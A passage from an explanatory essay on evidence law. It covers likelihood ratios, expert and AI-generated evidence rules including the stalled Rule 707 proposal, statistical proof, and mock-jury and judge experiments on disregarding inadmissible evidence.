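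The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the common use of likelihood ratios as a measure of relevance to Lempert's article. Lempert didn't want jurors to do the calculations. He shared critics' fear that numbers would crowd out evidence that is harder to quantify, and he offered the model only as a way to think about the rules. Judges applying Rule 403 rarely know the true ratio or the one a jury would use, so the model is more useful for explaining their task than for carrying it out.

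### Reliable evidence that courts exclude for other reasons

Some excluded evidence is strong proof. A murder weapon found in an illegal search proves as much as it would have if the search had been lawful, but courts may exclude it, mainly to deter illegal searches. A client's admission to a lawyer may be accurate, but privilege keeps it out so that clients can speak openly when they seek legal advice. Courts also exclude settlement offers when they are offered to prove liability, because people would be less willing to negotiate if their offers could be used against them.

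Ignoring evidence should make a jury more accurate only if the evidence would have misled it, for example because it was exaggerated. A jury that ignores an illegally seized murder weapon becomes less accurate. Researchers who test whether jurors obey an instruction to disregard evidence therefore need to report why the judge excluded it.

Lempert noted that most of the rules excluding particular kinds of relevant evidence have more than one justification. An offer to settle may be weak evidence of fault, since people pay to avoid the expense of a trial. Lawyers usually defend the rule excluding withdrawn guilty pleas on policy grounds, because admitting the plea would defeat the purpose of letting the defendant withdraw it. Lempert added the concern about overweighting.

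### Experts, visual aids and machines

Jurors can judge whether a neighbour had a clear view of a car, but they may be unable to judge a statistical model of drug side effects. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case over whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether the reasoning behind scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. Judges may ask whether the theory has been tested and peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether other scientists accept it. The error rate is close to what an evaluator measures by running an AI persuader on many claims with known answers.

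Rule 702, the federal rule on experts, has four requirements. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets all four. Furman explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight, letting the jury hear the expert and decide how much to believe. That defeats the purpose of having judges screen experts if jurors can't recognise a bad method. The amendment was also meant to stop experts from claiming more than their methods support, for instance by declaring a subjective forensic comparison 100% certain.

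A party that wants to exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 must show that it risks unfairly prejudicing or misleading the jury, while a party offering an expert under Rule 702 must first show that the expert is reliable. Both rules may apply to the same testimony, since a reliable expert can still present inflammatory material.

Lawyers also use charts, diagrams and animations to explain evidence. Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024, allows these illustrative aids unless unfair prejudice or a similar danger substantially outweighs their usefulness in helping the jury understand. The aids are not evidence, and jurors normally may not take them into the jury room. An animation of a car crash can make one side's theory look like a recording of what happened, and another animator could do the same for the opposing theory.

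The rules have a gap when an AI system provides the expertise. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who notes that no federal or state evidence rule directly bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An expert who relied on an AI system would have to show that it was reliable, but Rule 702 does not clearly apply to an officer who only typed in the question, because the officer is not testifying as an expert.

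The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The version it published in August 2025 applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same opinion from a person would count as expert testimony. Many commenters thought the term too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the machine. Furman describes a revised draft that refers to artificial intelligence instead and would require advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system produced its output reliably, though in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate.

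Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system works, a judge should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and presenting studies of its error rate. This approach seems sensible, because a system's fluent explanation of its answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. If the judge admits the output, the other side can't cross-examine the machine as it could a person, so the note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

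Rule 707 is still only a proposal. On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to send the revised draft out for another round of comments, planning to consult technology experts first. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee overseeing all federal court rules also declined to act in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

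Bellin proposes using the hearsay rule instead. Under that rule, witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them as proof that it is true, unless an exception applies. Bellin would extend the rule to the output of AI systems. The committee thought hearsay law a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with a machine. Bellin replies that the rule's exceptions are already a good way to sort acceptable AI statements from unacceptable ones. His proposal would stop the officer from quoting ChatGPT, and courts wouldn't need a new test of reliability. It is less clear whether it would work as well for a validated tool, such as a face-matching program with a measured error rate.

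### Statistics that would be the same whoever was responsible

Courts are also wary of some evidence that is accurate and easy to understand. Suppose an unidentified bus injures a pedestrian at night, and the Blue company runs 80% of the buses on that road. With no other evidence, Blue is 80% likely to be responsible. Civil cases usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, yet many lawyers think the pedestrian should lose. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts court rejected a similar claim against the only company licensed to run buses on a street. The court held that the evidence about the licence was not enough to win, though it did not exclude it.

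Blue's 80% share of the traffic would have been the same if another company's bus had hit the pedestrian. Across 1,000 such accidents, a lawyer could cite that figure equally well in the 800 that Blue caused and the 200 that it didn't, so its likelihood ratio within that set is 1. The jury can use it to set the starting odds, but not to distinguish the accidents Blue caused from the others. An eyewitness who says the bus was blue might be wrong more than 20% of the time, but would have been less likely to say so if the bus had been red.

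In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher connect this distrust to sensitivity, Nozick's condition that a person would not have believed a claim had it been false. A belief based only on Blue's share of the traffic is insensitive. Other statistical evidence, such as a DNA match, can support a sensitive belief, because there would probably have been no match if someone else had left the sample.

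Enoch, Spectre and Fisher don't think courts should pursue sensitivity for its own sake, since avoiding mistakes should matter more to a court than the philosophy of knowledge. They argue that insensitive evidence gives people poor incentives. In one example, 900 of 1,000 spectators got into a stadium without paying, and nobody recorded who paid. If the owner could win a lawsuit against any spectator by citing the 90% figure, buying a ticket would not protect anyone from losing. Evidence that depends on what a particular person did gives that person a reason to behave well.

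Preserving the incentive makes verdicts less accurate. Courts would decide 200 of the 1,000 accidents wrongly if they always held Blue liable, and 800 if they never held it liable on this evidence. Always blaming Blue would also give its competitors little reason to drive carefully, while never blaming anyone would weaken the incentive for every company. So the incentive argument is more convincing for the stadium than for the buses, where requiring companies to keep records of where their buses were may be a better solution.

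### The case for letting factfinders hear everything

Supporters of *free proof* think that the people deciding a case should hear all relevant evidence and weigh it without special rules. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, its best-known early advocate, thought that excluding evidence generally made injustice more likely, but he accepted exclusion to avoid excessive delay, expense or trouble. Many continental European courts are still closer to this approach than American ones. They let judges evaluate evidence freely, often require written reasons, and exclude some evidence mainly because of how the authorities obtained it.

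The argument for free proof starts from the fact that exclusion always discards information. Evidence that jurors overvalue may still support the correct conclusion. If jurors notice that something is missing, they may invent a worse explanation or distrust the lawyers, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Old Chief*. Exclusion also depends on judges being able to estimate how dangerous evidence would affect jurors without being misled by it themselves. Rule 104 exempts judges from most evidence rules when they decide what to admit, so they often see exactly what they keep from jurors. If judges can discount such material, perhaps ordinary people could too, given the right information.

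Courts also have reason to exclude such evidence because the parties choose what to present, and each wants to win. Prosecutors in Old Chief's case insisted on naming the assault, although a plain admission would have proved everything they needed. If courts admitted anything relevant, lawyers would have a strong reason to look for the evidence most likely to sway jurors improperly. Giving jurors enough background to correct for that influence can also take so long that a side issue dominates the trial.

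Lempert's model can put a rough number on this disagreement. If evidence has a true likelihood ratio of 2 but jurors treat it as 10, admitting it makes their odds five times too high, while excluding it makes them half what they should be, so exclusion leaves the jury closer to the correct odds. In general, exclusion is better by this measure when jurors give the evidence a ratio higher than the square of its true ratio. That threshold is 4 for evidence with a true ratio of 2, and 10,000 for evidence with a true ratio of 100.

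By this measure, free proof looks right for strong evidence and doubtful for weak evidence that provokes a strong reaction. The calculation treats doubling the correct odds as no worse than halving them. But in a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, so a judge should be willing to exclude the prosecution's evidence even when its effect is less exaggerated than the formula requires for exclusion.

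## How well do jurors discount evidence that should not sway them?

Jurors sometimes hear evidence that the judge would have kept from them, because a witness blurts it out or a lawyer asks an improper question. The judge usually tells them to ignore it, which is called an *instruction to disregard*, rather than starting again with a new jury. Experiments suggest that jurors obey only partly. They are fairly good at ignoring evidence that a judge has called unreliable, and much worse at ignoring evidence that seems accurate but that the law forbids for another reason.

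Appeal courts presume that jurors follow these instructions, but many lawyers doubt it. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers know the presumption is "unmitigated fiction".

### How mock trials work

Researchers can't hold a real trial twice, with and without the disputed evidence, so they recruit mock jurors, participants who decide a simulated case. Everyone gets the same basic evidence, but the researchers randomly vary whether the disputed item appears and what the judge says about it. A good experiment has at least three versions: one without the item, one with it, and one with the item and an instruction from the judge about it. Comparing verdicts in the first two shows how much the item sways people, and comparing the last two shows how much of that influence the instruction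 removes.

Many mock jurors are students who read a summary or watch a recording, then decide alone, knowing that nobody will go to prison. These limits may matter less than they seem to. Sklansky (2013) reviews 33 such experiments in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* and notes that comparisons of real and mock jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how they reason. Researchers also tend to write closely balanced cases, so evidence that shifts belief slightly can change many verdicts, though it might change few in a lopsided case.

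A more basic limit is that the defendants in these experiments are fictional, so there is no fact about whether they are guilty. The experiments can measure whether evidence changed verdicts, but not whether it made them more accurate.

### An instruction that backfired

In one of the earliest experiments, thirty mock juries listened to a recorded trial about a car crash. Broeder (1959) described the results in *The University of Chicago Jury Project*, and Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) give the figures in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* All but two of the juries found for the injured passenger. They awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned that the driver had no insurance, and $37,000 when they learned that the driver was insured and nobody objected. When a lawyer objected and the judge told them to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000.

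Insurance has no bearing on how badly the passenger was hurt, so jurors had no good reason to count it. Broeder thought the "fuss" over the insurance had drawn attention to it. But the experiment was small, with thirty juries split among three versions, and a few large awards could have moved an average by thousands of dollars. Some later experiments also found that instructions backfired, while others found that they had no effect or partly worked.

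Researchers who watched videotaped deliberations from fifty real civil trials in Arizona found that jurors often speculated about insurance even when nobody had mentioned it in court.

The idea that instructions to disregard evidence backfire can also hurt defendants. John Antonio Poole received a life sentence at eighteen after his lawyer failed to object to an inadmissible statement that implicated him. As Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) recount in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, a court held that the lawyer's failure was not ineffective assistance, because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it. Other courts regularly reject appeals for the opposite reason, that an instruction was enough to undo the harm.

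### Illegal recordings and inaudible ones

In 1997 Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers tested whether the reason for excluding evidence matters. College students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The case against him was weak, but some students also learned of a recorded phone call in which he incriminated himself to a friend. Wistrich and colleagues report how many students in each group convicted him.

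| What the students learned about the recording | Convicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge admitted it | 79% |
| The judge excluded it because police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge excluded it because it was too inaudible to tell what he said | 24% |

Participants who learned that the tape was inaudible convicted exactly as often as students who knew nothing about the recording. A simple inability to put an incriminating statement out of mind therefore doesn't explain why those who learned that the recording was illegal convicted more often. The lack of a warrant has no bearing on whether the man said those words, so a juror who wanted to reach the right verdict had good reason to keep using the illegal recording but none to keep using the inaudible one.

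Failing to disregard excluded evidence can be a sign that a juror is following the truth. A jury that perfectly obeyed instructions to ignore evidence such as an illegally seized murder weapon would often be less accurate. An experimenter who counted every use of excluded evidence as bias would miss this.

But accuracy can't have been the students' only concern. The instruction about the missing warrant cut the recording's influence from 55 percentage points to 31, even though the lack of a warrant didn't change what the recording proved. Some students seem to have cared about the rule for its own sake.

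An experiment outside the courtroom found a similar pattern. A student secretly working for the researchers told participants something unpleasant about a teaching assistant. Participants who hadn't heard the gossip rated the assistant's niceness at 9.33 out of 10, and those who had heard it gave her 6.58. When the student added that she shouldn't have said it, the rating was 6.71. When the student said she had been thinking of someone else, it was 8.09. People mostly discounted the story once they learned it was about another person, but they still rated the assistant more than a point lower than people who had never heard it. That remaining effect can't be truth-tracking, because the story no longer had anything to do with her.

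*Disentangling the Evidence* provides some further support for the result on unreliable recordings. Mock jurors in a murder case disregarded a recording that the judge had ruled unreliable, even when the same witness had also presented an incriminating letter. People can also overcorrect. In *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony* (2001), Sommers and Kassin found that mock jurors who enjoy effortful thinking were more prone to this, favouring the defendant more than if they had never heard the recording.

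In all these courtroom experiments, the judge told jurors what was wrong with the recording, so the results show that people can use a warning from someone they trust, but not that they can recognise weak evidence by themselves.

### Whether explanations help

In Kerri Pickel's 1995 experiment, as Sklansky summarises it, mock jurors disregarded hearsay whether or not the judge gave a legal explanation for excluding it, but they disregarded an earlier conviction only when the judge gave no explanation. This seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if jurors drop evidence when they have reason to think it is worthless, because an explanation should then sometimes help.

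The two sets of results may differ because jurors discount evidence when they have reason to doubt its accuracy, though this explanation was made after the fact. Jurors have a reason to disbelieve a recording if the judge says it is inaudible. But explaining the law on earlier convictions doesn't cast doubt on the conviction itself, and jurors may still think it reveals something about the defendant. They may also have doubted the hearsay without needing an explanation. This could account for a judge's explanation having no effect, but not for one making matters worse, so Pickel's jurors probably weren't responding to accuracy alone.

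A broader review adds support for the accuracy reading. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence still shifted verdicts in the direction it favoured after jurors were told to disregard it, an effect they describe as small but robust. Prosecution evidence had less influence when the judge said it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant than when the judge gave no reason or said it was illegally obtained. The studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a single randomised experiment, but it suggests that Kassin and Sommers's result was not a fluke.

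Steven Fein and colleagues tried making jurors suspicious instead. In one experiment, the defence lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony and questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing it. Verdicts then resembled those of people who had never heard the testimony. But suspicion may lead people to discard good evidence along with bad, because a lawyer can question a prosecutor's motives just as easily when the testimony is true.

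### Earlier convictions and taped confessions

Two recent projects looked for better remedies but, unexpectedly, neither could show that learning about a defendant's earlier conviction made people more likely to convict.

Sandberg and colleagues used the case of a man who shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. In their first experiment, they gave 322 participants different combinations of four additions to the standard instruction. The additions were promising at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence, advising future jurors on how to do so, hearing the judge explain that old convictions are less relevant, and hearing the defence lawyer suggest that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak.

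None of the four had a reliable effect alone. The only statistically significant result was for the combination of all four (p = 0.03). But the analysis tested fifteen effects, and chance would produce at least one result that strong more than a third of the time.

The second experiment tested the full combination on 624 people. Of those who never heard about the old conviction, 43.5% voted guilty. Among those who did hear about it, 44.7% voted guilty when there was no objection, 46.5% when they received the standard instruction, and 37.2% when they received the instruction and all four additions. These differences were not significant overall. The full combination led to significantly fewer guilty votes than the standard instruction only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone.

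Even if that difference is real, the additions may not have helped people disregard anything. The old conviction had no detectable effect, so there was little influence to remove. Participants who received all four additions also convicted less often than those who never heard about the old conviction. Those who received the additions had heard a defence lawyer call the prosecution's case weak, which could lower the conviction rate in any trial.

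Engel, Golder and Rahal (2026), in *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?*, compared earlier convictions with taped confessions in experiments with 1,432 Americans. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence about a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. Six points counted against him and six in his favour. In some versions, a co-worker or police officer mentioned his criminal past. In others, the prosecution played a recording, made without a warrant, in which he admitted the theft. The percentages below are approximate and are converted from the odds in the 2024 working paper by Engel and colleagues.

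| What participants heard | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Only the basic evidence | 56% |
| An earlier conviction or suspicion (five versions) | 47% to 61% |
| The taped confession, with no instruction | 94% |
| The confession and a plain instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| The confession and an explanation that the recording violated his constitutional rights | 83% |
| The confession, a warning that ignoring it is hard, and a request to make the effort | 75% |
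| The confession and a payment for matching the majority of people who hadn't heard it | 75% |

Every remedy reduced the confession's effect by about a third to a half. Explaining the legal violation worked no better than the plain instruction, as one would expect if jurors care mainly about whether the defendant did it.

The payment was a poor test of whether people could ignore the confession. A majority of those who hadn't heard it voted guilty, so someone who predicted that majority correctly would also have voted guilty and been paid. The 75% rate therefore doesn't show that participants failed at the task.

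Engel and colleagues also recruited some of these groups at different times, so the comparisons are less reliable than in a single randomised experiment. But in a version that added an arson charge, they recruited the groups with and without the confession at the same time, and the confession raised guilty verdicts from about 53% to 95%.

They describe the confession's influence as bias, which is legally correct, but nothing in the case suggested that the recording was false or unclear. If it was genuine, people who relied on it were more likely to be right about the theft.

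The results for earlier convictions are surprising, since the Supreme Court divided over the danger of such evidence in *Old Chief*, but they don't rule that danger out. Engel's team had about 80 people in each group and could easily have missed a ten-point effect in any one comparison, although the five versions together show no sign of one. Sandberg's team had about 155 in each group and could also have missed an effect of that size. An experiment at the London School of Economics in the early 1970s found that an earlier conviction raised guilty verdicts only when it was for a similar offence. But one of Engel's versions involved a theft from a customer at the same workplace, and even that had no significant effect.

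### Where jurors notice weak evidence and where they miss it

Jurors can recognise that evidence is weak and still let it influence them. Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, had 85 psychology students read transcripts of a murder trial. In some transcripts, the defendant confessed under either high or low pressure from police, and the judge either admitted or excluded the confession. The Jury Expert reports that students who rated the confession as less voluntary and believed it hadn't affected their decision still convicted more often than students who saw no confession.

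A confession made under pressure may be some evidence of guilt, if guilty suspects give in more often than innocent ones. So it isn't clear that these students should have ignored it completely. But they were wrong about their own reasoning, which means asking people whether something swayed them is a poor way to find out.

Jurors seem to do better when someone gives them an error rate. In a 1980 experiment that Sklansky mentions, mock jurors gave less weight to a lie detector test after the judge warned them that such tests were only 80% accurate. If a test is right 80% of the time for both liars and truth-tellers, its likelihood ratio is 4, so discounting it makes more sense than ignoring it. The experiment doesn't show whether jurors discounted it by the right amount.

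Hearsay may be less dangerous than courts assume. Sklansky finds little evidence that jurors overvalue it and some suggestion that they don't. Emotional material is more worrying, since Kari Edwards and Tamara Bryan concluded from their 1997 experiment that information is particularly hard to ignore when it arouses emotion. A gruesome photograph could be hard to ignore even if it doesn't help show who committed the crime.

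Knowing how events turned out can also distort people's judgement of earlier actions. Jonathan Casper of Northwestern University studied how jurors decide lawsuits against police over illegal searches. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that jurors awarded punitive damages in 52% of cases when the search had turned up wrongdoing, and in more than 65% when it had found nothing or the jurors didn't know the outcome. Telling jurors to ignore the outcome didn't seem to help.

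What officers find in a search doesn't change what they knew before it. Jurors might reason that officers who find something are more likely to have had good grounds for suspicion, which would make the outcome weak evidence about the officers' conduct. But even if that reasoning has some merit, jurors may also have cared less about the rights of someone who turned out to be guilty, which would make their response to the outcome improper.

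### Why people keep using what they should ignore

Psychologists have proposed several explanations. According to the best known, *ironic process theory*, people who try to suppress a thought have to check whether they are having it, which keeps it in mind. When researchers told students not to think of a white bear, they reported thinking of one more than once a minute. After the students stopped trying to suppress the thought, they had it more often than they otherwise would have. The theory predicts that jurors will find it harder to ignore evidence when they are also trying to follow a complicated trial.

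But as Sklansky stresses, jurors can set evidence aside without forgetting it. They can remember that a witness mentioned a recording and still decide not to rely on it. Kassin and Sommers's students did this with the inaudible tape, so the difficulty of suppressing a thought can't be the whole explanation.

In a 1977 experiment by Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery, mock jurors ignored police testimony that the judge had ruled inadmissible, but used it if the judge also firmly told them to disregard it. According to *When Objections Backfire*, jurors who received the firm order reported a greater desire to consider the testimony. This is consistent with *reactance*, which is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom.

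Sklansky points out that the objection in that experiment made little sense. The defence claimed that a police stakeout "did not legally extend to" what the officer had seen of the defendant. People may resist a forceful order more when the reason for it seems absurd. A strong instruction doesn't always provoke resistance, though. In a 2008 experiment, mock jurors followed an elaborate instruction to disregard police testimony but not a minimal one.

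A third idea, *mental contamination*, is that information changes how people understand everything else, and that these changes can last after they reject it. Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them invented scores. Even after learning that all the notes were fake, students with high scores still expected to do better at a real version of the task than students with low scores did. One had already put her apparent skill down to liking the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself, and she kept that explanation after the evidence for her skill was gone. Contamination could explain the point that the teaching assistant never recovered.

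Jurors' desire to reach the right verdict best explains why the reason for exclusion matters. It may also explain the results of a 1981 experiment by Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*. In it, 288 students watched a videotaped trial for a murder during a liquor store robbery. On Sklansky's reading, the students followed an instruction to disregard evidence against the defendant, but not one to disregard evidence in the defendant's favour. Jurors anxious not to convict an innocent person might well behave this way. But Wistrich and colleagues say the experiment found that the instructions had no effect on the use of either kind of evidence, so it is weak support for this explanation.

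These explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies. Showing that evidence is false should help people who want to be right, and a gentler instruction should help those who resent being told what to think. Neither will fully help people whose view of the case has already changed in ways they don't notice. The only reliable protection against that change is to keep people from hearing the evidence.

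### Whether deliberation helps

Most mock-jury experiments leave out deliberation. Having to give reasons aloud could make it harder for jurors to rely on inadmissible evidence. Carretta and Moreland (1983), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Inadmissible Evidence*, assigned 270 students to six-person juries and asked them about the defendant's guilt before and after deliberation. Telling jurors to disregard a recording reduced their use of it, especially after deliberation. When someone brings up inadmissible evidence in mock deliberations, other jurors often remind the group to disregard it.

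Two other experiments, from 1994 and 2000, also found that people followed instructions better after deliberating. In the 1994 experiment, discussion led jurors to vote as the judge had asked but didn't change their private beliefs. That is good enough for a court that wants a lawful verdict, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know what jurors believe.

Wistrich and colleagues cite a Canadian experiment from the 1970s, in which discussion increased the influence of an earlier conviction, as evidence that deliberation can make jurors worse at discounting evidence. But the experiment compared juries that heard about the conviction and received an instruction with juries that never heard about it. Discussion may have made the conviction more influential, but without a group that heard about the conviction and received no instruction, the experiment can't show whether discussion made the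 instruction less effective.

The evidence therefore leans slightly towards deliberation helping. Only four of the tests Steblay and colleagues analysed measured verdicts after deliberation.

### The case for imperfect instructions

Sklansky argues that lawyers and psychologists have been too quick to call jury instructions useless. Of the 33 experiments he reviewed, some found that instructions worked, some that they failed and some that they backfired, and almost none of the specific results had been replicated.

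Sklansky thinks several common flaws in the experiments make instructions look less effective than they are. Some experiments, like the Canadian one, compare people who heard the evidence and an instruction with people who never heard the evidence. He likens this to testing a drug by comparing sick people who took it with people who were never ill. The test can show whether the drug is a complete cure, but not whether it helps. Other experiments used instructions that could hardly have worked. In one, the judge told jurors to use a defendant's record only to help decide who had committed the bank robbery, which is the use the law is meant to prevent.

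He also suspects that researchers who expected instructions to fail were more likely to publish results that matched that expectation. That is plausible, but he doesn't measure the size of the distortion. His complaint that later writers misreport inconvenient findings is easier to check. The London experiment found that an instruction eliminated the effect of an earlier conviction, yet some later papers said the instruction had little or no effect. Sklansky's own article has also been misrepresented. He opens with the conventional view that instructions do not work, then calls it wrong or at best doubtful. A legal brief reproduced by Temple Law School quotes only the opening, as support for the view he rejects.

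His more important argument is that an instruction can be useful even if jurors don't obey it perfectly. When jurors overvalue a piece of evidence, getting them to rely on it less can be better than getting them to ignore it, as Lempert's likelihood ratios show. In the blood-type example, jurors who overvalue the evidence end up 91% sure of guilt when they should be 67% sure. If an instruction gets them to give the blood evidence a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 10, they will be 75% sure. If they obey perfectly and ignore the evidence, they will stay at 50%, which is further from the right answer.

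Partial obedience can also be enough when a rule is meant to influence behaviour outside court. Police have less reason to make illegal recordings if juries usually give such recordings little weight, even if some jurors still use them.

This argument is weakest for evidence as powerful as a confession. The Supreme Court refuses to rely on instructions when a jury has heard an involuntary confession, or when one defendant's confession strongly implicates another defendant in the same trial. Experiments by Engel and colleagues support that caution, since at least three quarters of the people they told to disregard a taped confession still voted to convict.

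## Do judges do better than jurors?

In a jury trial, the judge reviews disputed evidence and can keep it from the jury. In a bench trial, where there is no jury, a judge who excludes evidence must then decide the case as if they had never seen it. American courts presume that judges can do this. Experiments with real judges suggest that they often can't, although in two situations they showed no sign of being swayed by the excluded evidence.

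There are good reasons to expect judges to do better than jurors. They are usually better educated, they know what each rule is for, and they have years of practice at separating admissible from inadmissible evidence. A juror may see an order to ignore a confession as an obstacle to the right verdict, while a judge is more likely to accept the reason for it.

But Wistrich and colleagues point out that judges see much more inadmissible material than jurors do. Judges who are confident they can ignore it may take less care to avoid it. Most trial judges also decide alone, so they have no one to remind them to ignore a piece of evidence, as jurors sometimes do for each other.

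### Seven cases and 265 judges

Wistrich and colleagues recruited 265 sitting state and federal judges at five judicial conferences. The judges decided short written cases. Each case had a version with the problematic information and one without it, and each judge saw only one. In five of the seven cases, judges who saw the information ruled on whether they could use it before deciding the case. For those cases, the "with it" column counts only judges who ruled that they could not use it.

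| What judges had to ignore | What they decided | Without it | With it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 | Yes |
| A demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 | Yes |
| A private conversation with a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% | Yes |
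| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% | Yes |
| A plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 | Borderline |
| Facts prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months | Yes |
| What a police search found | Upheld the grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% | No |
| A confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% | No |

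The first two rows cover two versions of a case about a teacher who lost an arm when a delivery company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judges only had to set the damages. The materials reminded them that settlement talks are not evidence, but their awards still moved towards the lawyer's demand. The medians moved less than the averages, falling from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rising from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two groups that heard no figure had very different averages, even though their cases were almost identical.

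In the second case, a consultant claimed that over breakfast a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. On a recording, he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for one. Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from such a case.

Prior differences between the judges can't fully explain the result, although they could distort a comparison that counts only those who excluded the evidence. If the 36 judges who heard the recording had decided like those who didn't, about 20 would have found for the consultant. Only 7 of the 24 who excluded it did so, so the other 13 would have had to come from the remaining 12 judges, which is impossible. The same calculation rules out this explanation for the sexual history case.

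The sentencing case involved a man convicted of possessing methamphetamine. After prosecutors promised not to use what he told them against him, he revealed that he had helped make the drug and that a 15-year-old girl had often tried it for them. All but one of the judges who didn't know this gave him the minimum sentence of 78 months. The researchers excluded the other judge, who gave him less. Of the 13 judges who learned about the girl but refused the prosecution's request to take this into account, seven gave him more than the minimum.

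### Where judges resisted

In the search case, a police officer thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine near a parked car. Some judges decided whether to give him a warrant to search it. Others learned that he had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that evening. They decided whether to admit this evidence. Both groups had to judge whether the officer had good enough grounds for a search, and they answered almost identically.

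In the confession case, police kept questioning a robbery suspect after he had asked twice for a lawyer. He confessed two hours later and described where the robber had thrown away his mask and gun, details the police had not given him. Of the 54 judges who read this, 53 excluded the confession, and they convicted about as often as judges who had never seen it. Mock jurors told to disregard a confession have been much worse at doing so.

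These two results count against large effects but not modest ones. The search comparison had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, about the size of the effect in the sexual history case, but only a 21% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points.

Wistrich and colleagues were unsure why judges resisted in these two cases. Both involved constitutional rights, but the researchers doubted that judges would take the privacy of conversations with lawyers any less seriously. They tentatively suggested that judges are more careful when a higher court is likely to check their decision. Defendants often appeal convictions and rulings that a search was lawful, while appeal courts rarely overturn damages awards. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and seven cases are too few to test it. They also suggested that judges may rely on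 rules of thumb for familiar problems, such as not accepting a search based only on an officer's claim to have smelled drugs. A judge who applies such a rule has less need to estimate how suspicious the car was, so the murder weapon has less influence on the ruling.

Judges might also use inadmissible information on purpose. Dietvorst and Uri (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, argue that people often choose not to ignore what they are supposed to ignore. That could explain the consultant's case, since the recording suggests his claim was false. It explains the settlement case poorly, because it is hard to see why a judge's sense of justice would favour a lower award after a low demand and a higher one after a high demand.

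### Disobeying a rule and being misled

Most of the seven cases involved information that courts exclude for policy reasons, so obeying the rule could make a decision less accurate, as with the illegal recording that mock jurors heard about. The consultant's admission to his lawyer was probably the best evidence in the case. The judges who ignored the robbery suspect's confession and acquitted him, as the law required, were probably freeing a guilty man. These cases test whether judges can obey a rule, not whether worthless evidence can mislead them.

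Only the case about old convictions used a rule meant mainly to make decisions more accurate. A mechanic sought damages for pain after a machine injured his arm, and some judges learned that he had been convicted of swindling elderly people, most recently fourteen years earlier. Judges who excluded the convictions awarded 12% less on average than those who never heard about them. The gap would have been larger without one $10 million award in the group that excluded them. But the convictions had some value as evidence, because a swindler may be more likely to exaggerate his pain. The judges may have doubted his testimony, or they may just have disliked him, and the experiment doesn't show which.

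The settlement case is closer to a test of worthless evidence, since a lawyer can demand almost any amount, but a low demand might still suggest that the plaintiff thinks his case is weak. In earlier research, though, the same team found that judges' awards moved towards a number that was irrelevant to the case. This influence is truth-neutral because the number would affect awards in the same way whatever the injury was worth.

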